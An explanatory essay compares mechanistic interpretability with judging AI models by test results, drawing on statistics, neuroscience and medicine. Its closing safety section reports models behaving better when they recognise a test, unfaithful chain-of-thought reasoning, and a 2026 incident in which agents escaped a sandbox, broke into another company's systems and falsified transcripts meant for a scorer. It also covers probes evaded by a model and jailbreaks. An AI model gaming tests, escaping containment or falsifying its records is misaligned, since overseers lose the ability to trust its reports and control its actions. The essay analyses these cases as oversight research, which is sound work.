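# The demand to understand how AI systems work, and the case for judging them by performance alone

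## What it means to understand a neural network, and what it means to judge it by results

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain how neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognisers, produce their behaviour. Its practitioners record the activity of a trained network's parts and switch parts off to try to work out what each one contributes, roughly as neuroscientists study a brain. Many of them hold that nobody knows a system well enough until someone can explain its internal workings, however good its test scores. Many other machine learning researchers assume that measured results are enough, and some interpretability researchers now value work on internals only where it improves a measured result. The disagreement affects practical choices, such as what evidence a developer should have before releasing a model.

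### Networks that nobody designed in detail

An artificial neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of neurons. A neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total. One common rule replaces negative totals with zero, which makes the neuron's output, its activation,

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

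where the $x$'s are the incoming numbers, the $w$'s are the weights and $b$ is a constant. A positive weight means that activity in the earlier neuron excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. In an image classifier, pixel values enter the first layer and scores for the possible labels leave the last. InceptionV1, the image classifier on which much early interpretability research took place, has around 10,000 distinct neurons.

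Nobody chooses a neural network's weights by hand. They start at random values. A training program then shows the network examples, computes how far its outputs are from the desired ones (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After enough repetitions, the network works. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers therefore design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

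*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives a plain account of the transformer, the design that large language models use. The software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The layers then adjust each vector to reflect the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" might begin with elements of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal part if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. It is trained mostly by predicting the next token in enormous quantities of text. Further rounds of training reward it for following instructions and giving answers that human raters prefer.

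The running vector for each token has a name, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the stream is therefore just the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Two sorts of layer alternate. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") consist of ordinary neurons and work on each token separately. Attention layers consist of attention heads, which move information between tokens. The contribution of one head to token $i$ is

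$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at token $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ fix what the head copies and how it writes the copy into the stream. Where a head looks and what it copies are thus separate matters, and a researcher can study them separately. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers.

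Engineers know every step of this arithmetic, but this doesn't help much because they can't explain what the billions of learned weights do. Keller and Eisenmann point out that the chips follow simple rules, that the software is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, and that the developers specify the training objective. Yet large models show capabilities nobody can predict from the objective, the training data and the architecture.

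### Scores, tests and mechanisms

A performance metric is a number that scores a system's output, regardless of how the system produced it. Examples include accuracy (the share of right answers) and prediction loss. A benchmark is a standard set of questions with known answers, used to compute such a number. Black-box evaluation is any way of judging a system only from its inputs and outputs, which includes benchmarks as well as long conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

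Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare this approach to behaviourism, which dominated academic psychology in the 1950s and early 1960s and tried to explain behaviour by stimulus and response alone. They argue that most deep learning research still rests on the behaviourist assumption. Psychologists abandoned behaviourism because it could not account for language acquisition, problem-solving or working memory, and Davies and Khakzar hope for a similar turn in the study of networks. The comparison is suggestive, but behaviourism's failure as a theory of the human mind does not settle whether behavioural tests are enough to decide if a machine is fit for a job. Examiners and employers still use such tests on people.

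The alternative is to look for a mechanism. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) takes its definition from the philosophers of science Bechtel and Abrahamsen, who define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, what they do, and how they fit together. An explanation therefore has to show how the parts interact to produce the behaviour, not just list the parts and what each responds to.

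Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. They sensibly concede a point to those who judge AI systems by performance, since under this definition an explanation must be tested by its predictions and practical results. The two camps therefore share much of the same standard, but they still disagree about whether looking inside a network yields predictions that testing from outside cannot.

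### Two classifiers with the same score

Suppose two image classifiers each sort 1,000 photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. In 950 of the photographs the background matches the bird, with waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. In the other 50 it does not. The shape classifier uses the bird's outline and gets 95% right whatever the background. The background classifier ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever there is water in the picture. It gets all 950 matching photographs right and the other 50 wrong, so it also scores 95%.

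In a new collection, the background might fit the label only half the time. If $m$ is the share of photographs whose background fits the label, a classifier's score is $m$ times its accuracy on those photographs plus $(1-m)$ times its accuracy on the rest.

| | Accuracy where background matches | Accuracy where it does not | Score at $m$ = 95% | Score at $m$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape classifier | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
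| Background classifier | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% |

The background classifier has dropped to the level of a coin toss, and nothing in the original score gave warning of it.

Researchers deliberately created this situation in the Waterbirds dataset by pasting birds cut from one photo collection onto backgrounds from another. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background in the training images, compared with half in the test images. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), a network with ordinary training reached only 60% accuracy on the mismatched groups. A network that used only the background would score zero there, so this one had presumably learned to use both the bird and the background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still uses the dataset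 to test a remedy. Such shortcuts also arise unintentionally. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

The example is a good argument against trusting one average, but a weaker one against black-box evaluation. The middle columns of the table separate the two classifiers perfectly, and filling them in takes only a sorted set of photographs. But somebody has to suspect first that the background matters. A researcher who examined the network's internals might find a water detector contributing to the "waterbird" label without suspecting it beforehand. That possibility is a large part of the appeal of looking inside, though how often it works in practice is an empirical question.

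### Explaining a model and explaining a decision

When a medical program flags a patient's scan, the patient may want to know why. A researcher may want to know how the program tells diseased tissue from healthy tissue in general. Sharkey and colleagues treat explaining a particular decision and explaining how a model solves a whole class of problems as separate threads of research. They reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the second.

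Methods for explaining single decisions mostly estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For an image, the result is often a saliency map, a picture that highlights the influential pixels. Davies and Khakzar class such methods with behaviourism because the methods relate outputs to inputs and leave out the internal processing, but they consider these explanations complementary to explanations of that processing. In the bird example, a saliency map that highlighted the water around one duck would give a researcher good reason to be suspicious of the classifier. It would not show what the classifier does with other photographs, or which parts of the network are responsible. A correct diagram of the network's internal computation could answer such questions, yet it might be of no use to the person with the scan.

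### The comparison with brain research

The research programme behind the mechanistic stance took shape when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) published *Zoom In*. They observed that most interpretability research looked for simple explanations of an entire network. They asked what would happen if researchers instead seriously investigated each neuron, and even each weight, and spent thousands of hours tracing the connections. They compared this approach to the microscope, which changed the subject matter of biology by letting biologists study cells.

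"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" claims that neural networks consist of understandable features, that these features connect into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. The paper calls all three claims speculative and cites Theodor Schwann as a precedent. He made three claims about cells in 1839, of which two have lasted and one was badly wrong.

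The team took some of its methods from the study of vision in animals. To show that a family of neurons in InceptionV1 detects curves, they collected the photographs that activate each neuron most, presented artificial curves of varying angle and curvature, and rotated images to find the orientation at which one neuron stops responding and its neighbour starts, a property neuroscientists call tuning. They then did something no one can do with an animal. They worked out a curve-detecting procedure from the weights, set new weights by hand to carry out the same procedure, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

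*Zoom In* also proposed a standard of success for the field, which had no agreed way to evaluate its results. Some researchers wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods, and others wanted studies of whether the methods helped users. Olah and colleagues suggested treating a network as biologists treat an organism, by making claims about it that could turn out false. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights change. A forum post welcoming *Zoom In* attributed to Olah the broader belief that machine learning should become more like the natural sciences and seek understanding first.

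Olah and colleagues found from the start that some neurons are hard to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they could find nothing that these have in common. They called such neurons polysemantic and suspected that networks represent more features than they have neurons, an idea known as superposition.

### The standard methods

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. It may correspond to one neuron, but often it is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. A circuit is a set of connected features or other components that carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, for example, a car detector uses wheel detectors for the lower part of its field of view and window detectors for the upper part.

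Neuroscientists use a method called decoding, in which they record from many cells and try to work out what an animal is seeing or about to do. The similar method for neural networks is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a given piece of information from a network's activations. Davies and Khakzar give the example of a probe that takes a language model's vectors for the words of a sentence and predicts which are nouns and which are verbs. A powerful enough probe can learn to tell nouns from verbs by itself, regardless of what the model represents, which is one reason to keep probes simple. Even a simple probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

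To find out what the model uses, researchers have to intervene. In ablation, they switch off a component, as a lesion does in a brain, and see what changes. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) mentions a game-playing program that researchers blinded to one particular enemy by ablating features, while leaving its other skills intact. Activation patching is a more delicate intervention, in which researchers run the network on two inputs, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the output changes accordingly. If replacing a single activation changes the answer from "duck" to "sparrow", that activation carries information the decision depends on.

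Steering, the counterpart of electrical stimulation, changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic briefly released a version of its chatbot Claude in which engineers had turned up the activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. A neuroscientist recalls in the blog post *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) that this version would bring any conversation back to the bridge.

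### Where the comparison breaks down

Olah's 2021 note mostly lists ways in which networks are easier to study than brains. A researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of images, without noise or fatigue. A network's file contains every connection and its exact strength, whereas neuroscientists struggle to map which neurons connect to which. There can also be far fewer neurons to study. The early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct neurons by a generous count, while the first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million. And although no two animals have the same brain, different laboratories can study the same network, down to a numbered neuron that they all know as a car detector.

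Complete access to a network is still far from understanding it. According to *Visualizing Weights*, a later article in the same series as *Zoom In*, the difficulty is working out what all the visible numbers represent. Neuroscientists had already considered a similar problem. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) asks what it would mean to understand an artificial network whose connections, activity and entire training history are known. One of its examples is a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose activity stays within six dimensions. Six variables could describe what such a network does, so understanding may not have to proceed neuron by neuron.

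Artificial networks could also help neuroscientists test their own methods. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that they should run such tests because they have little evidence that their tools work. Not all neuroscientists are interested in studying these networks, however. The blog post reports that when Olah asked for help with language models at a large computational neuroscience conference in 2026, the audience applauded a hostile question. The post's author accepted that such models are easier to study than brains, but thought that many in the audience just wanted to understand animals. Researchers who study artificial networks also have no agreed framework yet, despite this easier access. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls their field "pre-paradigmatic", as *Zoom In* had five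 years earlier.

### Marr's three levels

Part of the trouble is that "how does it work?" can mean several things. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation. The computational level covers what a system computes and why. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the system encodes its inputs and outputs and what procedure it uses to turn one into the other. The level of implementation covers how physical hardware carries out that procedure. Researchers use the methods described above to look for explanations at different levels, though the boundaries between levels are not sharp.

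| Marr's level | What it asks of the bird classifier | Methods that work mainly at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What labels does it give to which photographs, and what is the task? | Performance metrics, black-box evaluation |
| Representation and algorithm | Does it encode outline or water, and how does it get from there to a label? | For representations: probes, steering, and sparse autoencoders (second networks that re-express activations as a few features each). For the algorithm: circuit analysis, activation patching |
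| Implementation | Which neurons and weights carry this out? | Study of single neurons and weights, ablation |

Applying the scheme to networks takes some interpretation. For Keller and Eisenmann, the hardware is the computer chip, which engineers understand very well. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) instead places the network's weights and units at the bottom level, as the counterpart of brain tissue, and the table follows that usage. At the middle level, Davies and Khakzar note that it is true but trivial to say that a model's representations are its vectors and its algorithm is the sequence of matrix multiplications, because this leaves out what the vectors stand for and what the multiplications accomplish.

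Even at the top level, a test score does not fully determine which function a network computes. The shape classifier and the background classifier compute different functions, since they give different labels to a duck on a lawn. But a benchmark tests only a limited number of photographs, and if few of them show ducks on lawns, the two classifiers can get the same score.

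## Arguments from science and medicine about prediction and explanation

Well before modern AI, people argued over whether good predictions are enough. Statisticians debated the question in 2001 and anticipated much of the later dispute over neural networks. Neuroscientists and medical ethicists are still debating it in their own fields. People disagree partly because they want different things from an explanation.

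### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictured nature as a black box that takes in variables $x$ and puts out a response $y$. He described two cultures among people who analyse data. Data modellers, who he guessed made up 98% of statisticians, assume a formula for the inside of the box, often a weighted sum of the variables plus random noise. They estimate the weights and check whether the formula fits. Algorithmic modellers treat the inside of the box as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts $y$ well, judging it by its accuracy on new cases.

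Breiman had worked as a consultant for thirteen years. In one project, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which of thousands of compounds contained chlorine, but had too few chemists to read all the mass spectra (charts of the weights of a compound's fragments). Breiman used a decision tree, a branching sequence of yes-or-no questions, which was right 95% of the time both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. When he returned to a university, he found many articles that began by assuming a formula and seldom reported how well it predicted. He objected that such articles draw conclusions about the formula's mechanism, which may differ from nature's.

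Usually more than one formula fits the same data well. Anyone who picks five predictors from a list of 30 has about 140,000 sets to choose from, and many of these may predict almost equally well while differing on which factors matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same incident. He also found it in neural networks. When he trained a small one 100 times on the same simple data, from different random starting weights, he got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. It is therefore not unusual for two bird classifiers to score equally well but work differently.

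Breiman's most persuasive example uses the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Logistic regression, a standard formula in medical journals, got 17.4% of the outcomes wrong, not much better than the 20.6% error from predicting that everyone survives. Of the 19 variables, 7 and 11 were the most important in the regression. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, got 12.3% wrong. To find out which variables the forest's predictions depended on, Breiman scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the error rose. It rose most for variables 12 and 17, and a forest that used either of them alone had an error of only 14.3%. He concluded that the more accurate model also gives better information about nature, and he advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why.

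Breiman's famous defence of prediction therefore still allows a role for understanding, but his hepatitis example also shows a limit of his method. Variables 12 and 17 are highly correlated, and either is enough for prediction. A doctor who hoped to save patients by changing one of them would need to know which, if either, affects survival, and the random forest cannot show this.

The statistician D. R. Cox made a related point in a comment published with the article. Cox accepted, "somewhat against the grain", that a purely empirical approach is sometimes better, as in real-time flood forecasting. But much prediction concerns conditions quite different from those in the data, such as what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Cox argued that without some understanding of the underlying process, answers to such questions become more and more tentative.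 Breiman quoted the passage and replied "I agree", though he thought of these as cases where data are scarce. His agreement is a large concession if AI systems often meet situations that were missing from their test sets. Another commentator, Brad Efron, considered prediction by itself only occasionally sufficient. The post office can use any program that reads addresses correctly, but the ultimate purpose of most statistical surveys is to find causes.

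*Breiman's two cultures* (2021) objects that the division overlooks mechanistic models, which researchers derive from scientific theory. An explanation of how a neural network works should resemble a mechanistic model more than a logistic regression, because its terms have to correspond to real parts of the network. Researchers can also check this correspondence directly, because they can inspect the inside of a network, unlike the inside of nature's black box.

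### How a wrong model can predict better

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, showed why the truest model may not predict best. In explanatory modelling, researchers use statistics to test a causal theory, and they succeed to the extent that their formula matches the real causal relation. In predictive modelling, they use any method that predicts new observations well, and the associations it relies on need not be causal.

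The difference shows up in the standard breakdown of a model's expected squared error on a new case:

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \text{bias}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x))$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the model's prediction, and $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is noise that no model can remove. Bias is the error from assuming the wrong form of relation, and the last term is the error from estimating the model's constants from a limited sample. Explanatory modellers try to minimise bias, while predictive modellers try to minimise the total and will accept some bias if it reduces the last term by more.

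For example, suppose a food supplement improves a health score slightly, so that $Y = 0.1x + \text{noise}$, where $x$ is $+1$ for people who take it and $-1$ for people who do not, and the noise has variance 1. A researcher who assumes the right form has to estimate the 0.1 from $n$ people, which adds $1/n$ to the error. A researcher who wrongly assumes that the supplement does nothing adds only a squared bias of $0.1^2 = 0.01$. With 20 people, the true theory has an expected error of 1.05 and the false one 1.01. The true theory predicts better only when there are more than 100 people.

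This reason for distrusting scores is probably somewhat weaker for today's large networks, because developers train them on so much data. However, more data does not solve the problem of associations that are real in the data but not causal. For example, a million more photographs of ducks on water would not make the classifier that relies on backgrounds any better at recognising ducks.

Shmueli mostly criticised researchers who explain and never predict. Of 1,072 papers in the two leading information systems journals from 1990 to 2006, 52 empirical ones made predictive claims, and only seven of those included proper predictive modelling or testing. Researchers can test a theory by comparing its predictions with those of a purely predictive model. If the theory predicts far worse, it has missed a good deal about the phenomenon. Interpretability researchers can similarly test an explanation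 by checking how much of a network's behaviour it reproduces.

### Causes as predictions that survive intervention

Neuroscientists traditionally looked for causes, while machine learning engineers built predictors. *Trading places*, a March 2026 essay in The Transmitter, describes how each field has been adopting the other's habits. Rakaar's reading notes *causality, prediction in neuro, ai* (2026) credit the essay to Gershman, presumably Sam Gershman, a Harvard psychologist who studies the computational mechanisms of learning. Neuroscientists now have Brain-Score, a platform that ranks models by how well they predict recorded neural responses. They also train foundation models, large networks that learn from vast amounts of neural data, and test them on their predictions. Meanwhile, some machine learning researchers have taken up ablation and the study of single neurons.

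Brain-Score is a performance metric for theories of the brain, so it shares the weakness of other such metrics. *Trading places* illustrates the problem with L-DOPA, a drug that relieves Parkinson's symptoms by raising dopamine levels but can also cause headaches. A learning algorithm might therefore accurately predict a patient's relief from the patient's headaches. But if the patient takes Tylenol, the headaches go away and the relief stays, so that prediction fails, while one based on dopamine would still hold.

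Many statisticians use this contrast to define what a causal explanation has to achieve. It has to be an invariant prediction, one that continues to hold when conditions change. In symbols, a set of variables $X$ passes the test if

$$P_e(Y \mid X) = P_{e'}(Y \mid X)$$

for every pair of conditions $e$ and $e'$ under consideration, where $Y$ is the outcome and the conditions include deliberate interventions on anything other than $Y$ itself. If $X$ is headaches, the two sides differ as soon as $e'$ includes Tylenol. If $X$ is the dopamine level, they agree.

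The definition gives people who care about performance a reason to test under interventions. However, *Trading places* argues that invariance is necessary for a causal explanation but does not by itself reveal the mechanism. For example, a patient's dose of L-DOPA also predicts relief with or without Tylenol, so it passes the invariance test as well as dopamine does. Yet someone who knew only the doses would not know that dopamine was involved. To find that out, researchers would have to measure dopamine, or block its action and see whether the drug still worked. A mechanism consists of many predictions about what happens when someone interferes with the parts, and checking those predictions requires access to the parts.

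On this argument, Brain-Score and neural foundation models cannot replace explanation as long as neuroscientists want explanations. The essay also gives reasons to doubt the methods for finding explanations. The number of experiments needed for a complete account of a circuit can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Interventions can also mislead researchers, who have changed a network's output by manipulating a subnetwork and wrongly concluded that the subnetwork was responsible for the function. They have also produced specific changes in a behaviour by editing weights outside the part of the network where their tests had located that behaviour.

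### Medicine without mechanisms

Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that they prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism. They have given lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and its mechanism remains uncertain. The justification for these treatments is evidence that they help. London argues that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a hospital that rejected a more accurate system because no one could explain it could harm patients.

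Understanding only part of a mechanism can be worse than understanding none of it if it persuades people to skip a clinical trial. In the 1980s many cardiologists gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found in 1989 that patients on two of them died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

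Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, build a theory of trust on this point. They argue that a doctor may believe the output of an opaque system if the system is a reliable process, meaning one that gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from validation, robustness tests, expert knowledge and the record of earlier uses. They add that reliability does not settle whether the doctor should act on the output, which is partly an ethical question. They also doubt that using a second algorithm to explain the first would help, since the doctor would then have to trust the second. A similar problem has already arisen in neuroscience, where one group modelled brain recordings with a transformer and then fitted a sparse autoencoder to the transformer, hoping to find something a human could read.

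Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people who ask for interpretability usually want something further, such as a justification for a decision or protection against discrimination, and that there may be more direct ways to get it. To find out whether a lending program discriminates, an auditor can compare its decisions across groups and examine the data that went into it. The argument seems right for harms that somebody already suspects, but it is less reassuring about shortcuts such as the fishermen's fingers, which few auditors would think to look for.

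### When conditions change

Rudin (2019) makes the best-known case against black boxes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Some of her arguments would apply even to a very accurate system. COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, takes in more than a hundred pieces of information. If a clerk mistypes one of them, nobody who sees only the score can tell. A judge who knows something about the case that is not on the form also cannot adjust the score sensibly, because the judge does not know what it already takes into account.

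Rudin also notes that during the 2018 California wildfires, a proprietary model that Google used rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding their cars covered in ash. Testing the model on ordinary days would not have caught this failure.

The comparison with drugs is weakest here. Doctors can apply the results of an aspirin trial to next year's patients because human bodies change little from year to year, and because the trial tests an intervention by giving the drug to some people at random and withholding it from others. Many evaluations of AI systems only compare predictions with stored records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how models learned from such records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital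 had used the prediction to send them home, they would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

These points don't refute London's argument, but they limit it to systems that developers test the way companies test drugs, with a defined use, a comparison group and follow-up after release. A program that reads one type of scan could meet that standard, but it's much harder to see how a general chatbot could, because people use it for whatever they like and its developer replaces it with a new version every few months.

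Rudin's argument also only partly supports mechanistic interpretability. She wants people to build models they can read from the start, and she denies that this usually makes the models less accurate. She distrusts explanations of black boxes because an explanation that matched the model in every case would replace it, and any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. This goes a bit too far, since "It adds the two numbers" may describe a circuit of several hundred weights exactly and still be far easier to understand than the weights. For the messier behaviour of large models, though, any explanation is likely to be partial, and Rudin is right that a user needs to know where it fails.

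### What the understanding is for

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) compare the study of neural networks to biology. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and no single level is the true one. Which level matters depends on what a researcher wants to do. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should likewise judge a way of dividing a network into parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and should stop looking for the one correct division.

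If the aim is control, the case for understanding mechanisms is strong because, as Williams and colleagues note, knowing which parts produce a behaviour helps people see how to change it. For example, researchers found in 1960 that the brains of Parkinson's patients were short of dopamine, and doctors then tried L-DOPA, the substance from which the body makes dopamine. People can also gain control by trial and error, as they did with aspirin, provided they have a treatment to try and can tolerate the failures.

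Prediction in new cases is more contested. Zador (2026), in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, compares AI models with the epicycles that astronomers used for a thousand years to predict planetary motion without understanding it. His main evidence comes from Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who used Newton's laws to generate tens of millions of artificial planetary orbits and trained a transformer on them. The transformer predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to output the forces between the bodies, the results were nonsense, and they implied a different law of gravity depending on which part of the data the researchers examined. Zador concludes that the transformer had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb, which could never be used to send a rocket to the moon.

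The experiment is good evidence that a system can make excellent predictions without learning the underlying law, but weaker evidence that researchers need to look inside it. They could have exposed the same gap from outside by testing the transformer on a rocket, or on an arrangement of planets unlike those in its training data. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about behavioural research, which they think people confuse too readily with benchmarks. Carefully chosen edge cases and the pattern of a system's failures can rule out some hypotheses about how it works. Zador also oversimplifies the history. He writes that accuracy barely improved when Newton replaced the old astronomy, but Kepler's tables of 1627 had already predicted planetary positions much better than earlier tables, so the better theory also performed better.

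Neuroscientists disagree about how much they can achieve with predictive models. Gessell, in *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience*, recalls a lunch in 2016 at which a student asked Jack Gallant, known for reconstructing what people see from their brain scans, about explaining mental processes. "I don't care about explaining anything," Gallant answered. "All I care about is predicting." An essay in The Transmitter's *The big picture* series argues that neuroscientists must train large models on vast amounts of data to gain insight into complex recordings. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* reports that such models partly generalise across species, brain regions and tasks, which suggests that they capture some real regularity. The article also asks whether anyone will be able to understand it. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Future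 of AI brain models sparks debate* still found the field divided.

Philosophers disagree as well. In Brain Inspired's *BI 072 Mazviita Chirimuuta* (2020), Mazviita Chirimuuta holds that understanding does not require a literally true account, and that the models that predict best may give less understanding. Crook and Kästner reply in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that artificial networks are hard to understand, but that there is no fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a model with billions of weights gives little understanding to someone who only runs it but may give a good deal to someone who spends years experimenting on it.

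Some people want to understand networks, as others want to understand brains, because they are curious. No test score could satisfy that curiosity, and neither London's argument nor Krishnan's gives them a reason to stop. But curiosity can't justify requiring an explanation before a hospital or a company uses a system. Zador acknowledges the equivalent problem in his own field. The United States spends about 250 times as much on its two main science agencies as on its arts endowment, and he doubts that it does so because the public finds understanding beautiful. He expects that the public would accept useful predictions without any understanding.

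## The dispute in AI safety over whether testing behaviour is enough

AI safety researchers, who try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, mostly want to understand neural networks because they worry about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model could be harder to catch than a classifier that relies on backgrounds, because it might recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

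### The argument for looking inside

The safety argument has four steps:

1. Developers can test a model in only a small share of the situations it will meet after release.
2. A capable model may recognise a test and act differently because of it.
3. Passing tests therefore does not show what the model will do elsewhere.
4. Evidence from inside the model could help to show it.

Hardly anyone disputes that tests cover few situations, and even perfectly representative tests leave a gap. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each situation, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is still 5% when

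$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that passes 1,000 tests could still plausibly have a failure rate of 0.3%. In a product that handles a million requests a day, that would mean 3,000 failures a day. Developers can reduce the uncertainty by running more tests, as long as the tests resemble real use.

More tests do not correct the results for a model that recognises when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises a share $r$ of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves at rate $p$ the rest of the time. The measured failure rate is then $(1-r)p$, however many tests are run. If the model recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate is a fifth of the true rate, and if it recognises all of them, the measured rate is zero.

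Researchers had predicted for years that models would behave differently when they suspected a test, but according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they saw only minor signs of it before 2025. That year Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in tests once researchers had suppressed its awareness of being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one language model to turn another's activations into a written description and a second to reconstruct the activations from that description. When the researchers applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model apparently took a situation for a test but did not say so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation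 of its safety case the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

People disagree more about whether these facts mean that passing tests "does not show" what a model will do, because the answer depends on how much proof they want. Tests still provide some evidence, and testers can make them more realistic. Testers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. This counts as black-box evaluation because the text is an output, but it often reveals far more than the answer does.

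A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, gave an example in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A model asked whether magnesium has a larger atomic number than aluminium, and then whether aluminium has a larger one than magnesium, would sometimes answer yes to both and write a justification for each. Nanda thinks that requiring the reasoning to match every time is too strict a standard. In his view, what matters for safety is whether a model could carry out something as difficult as an escape or a sabotage without writing any of it down.

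An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence for both views. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reviews the official reports. The outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' writing. They found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify these transcripts, because they believed a scorer would read them, and had succeeded on a small scale in roughly 7% of those the investigators evaluated. As far as the reports reveal, nobody examined the model's activations. However, OpenAI stated that its usual system for monitoring the chain of thought would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. The incident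 therefore shows that agents may tamper with their transcripts, but it does not show that reading the transcripts would have failed.

The claim that internal evidence would do better is the most disputed of the four. Henry argues for it on the grounds that reading activations does not require the model's cooperation. A model cannot use or avoid an idea without representing it somewhere in its activations, and a probe can sometimes detect that representation. But Henry also cites an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. Internal evidence can therefore be faked, though this is harder than faking a polite answer.

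### Amodei's brain scan and the 2027 target

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the best-known version of the argument that testing behaviour is not enough. Amodei compares searching for deceit by talking to a model with asking people whether they are terrorists. The questioner may learn something from how they answer, but nobody should rely on it. He attributes many other risks to the same ignorance of how models work. For example, developers can find a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safety rules, only by trying prompts until one works. If they could see what knowledge a model contains and how its refusals work, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

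Amodei also thinks that not knowing how models work internally has kept people from settling the argument about risk. Some find the theoretical case for deceptive AI compelling and others find it laughable. He sympathises with both, since nobody has caught a model "red-handed" thinking about power.

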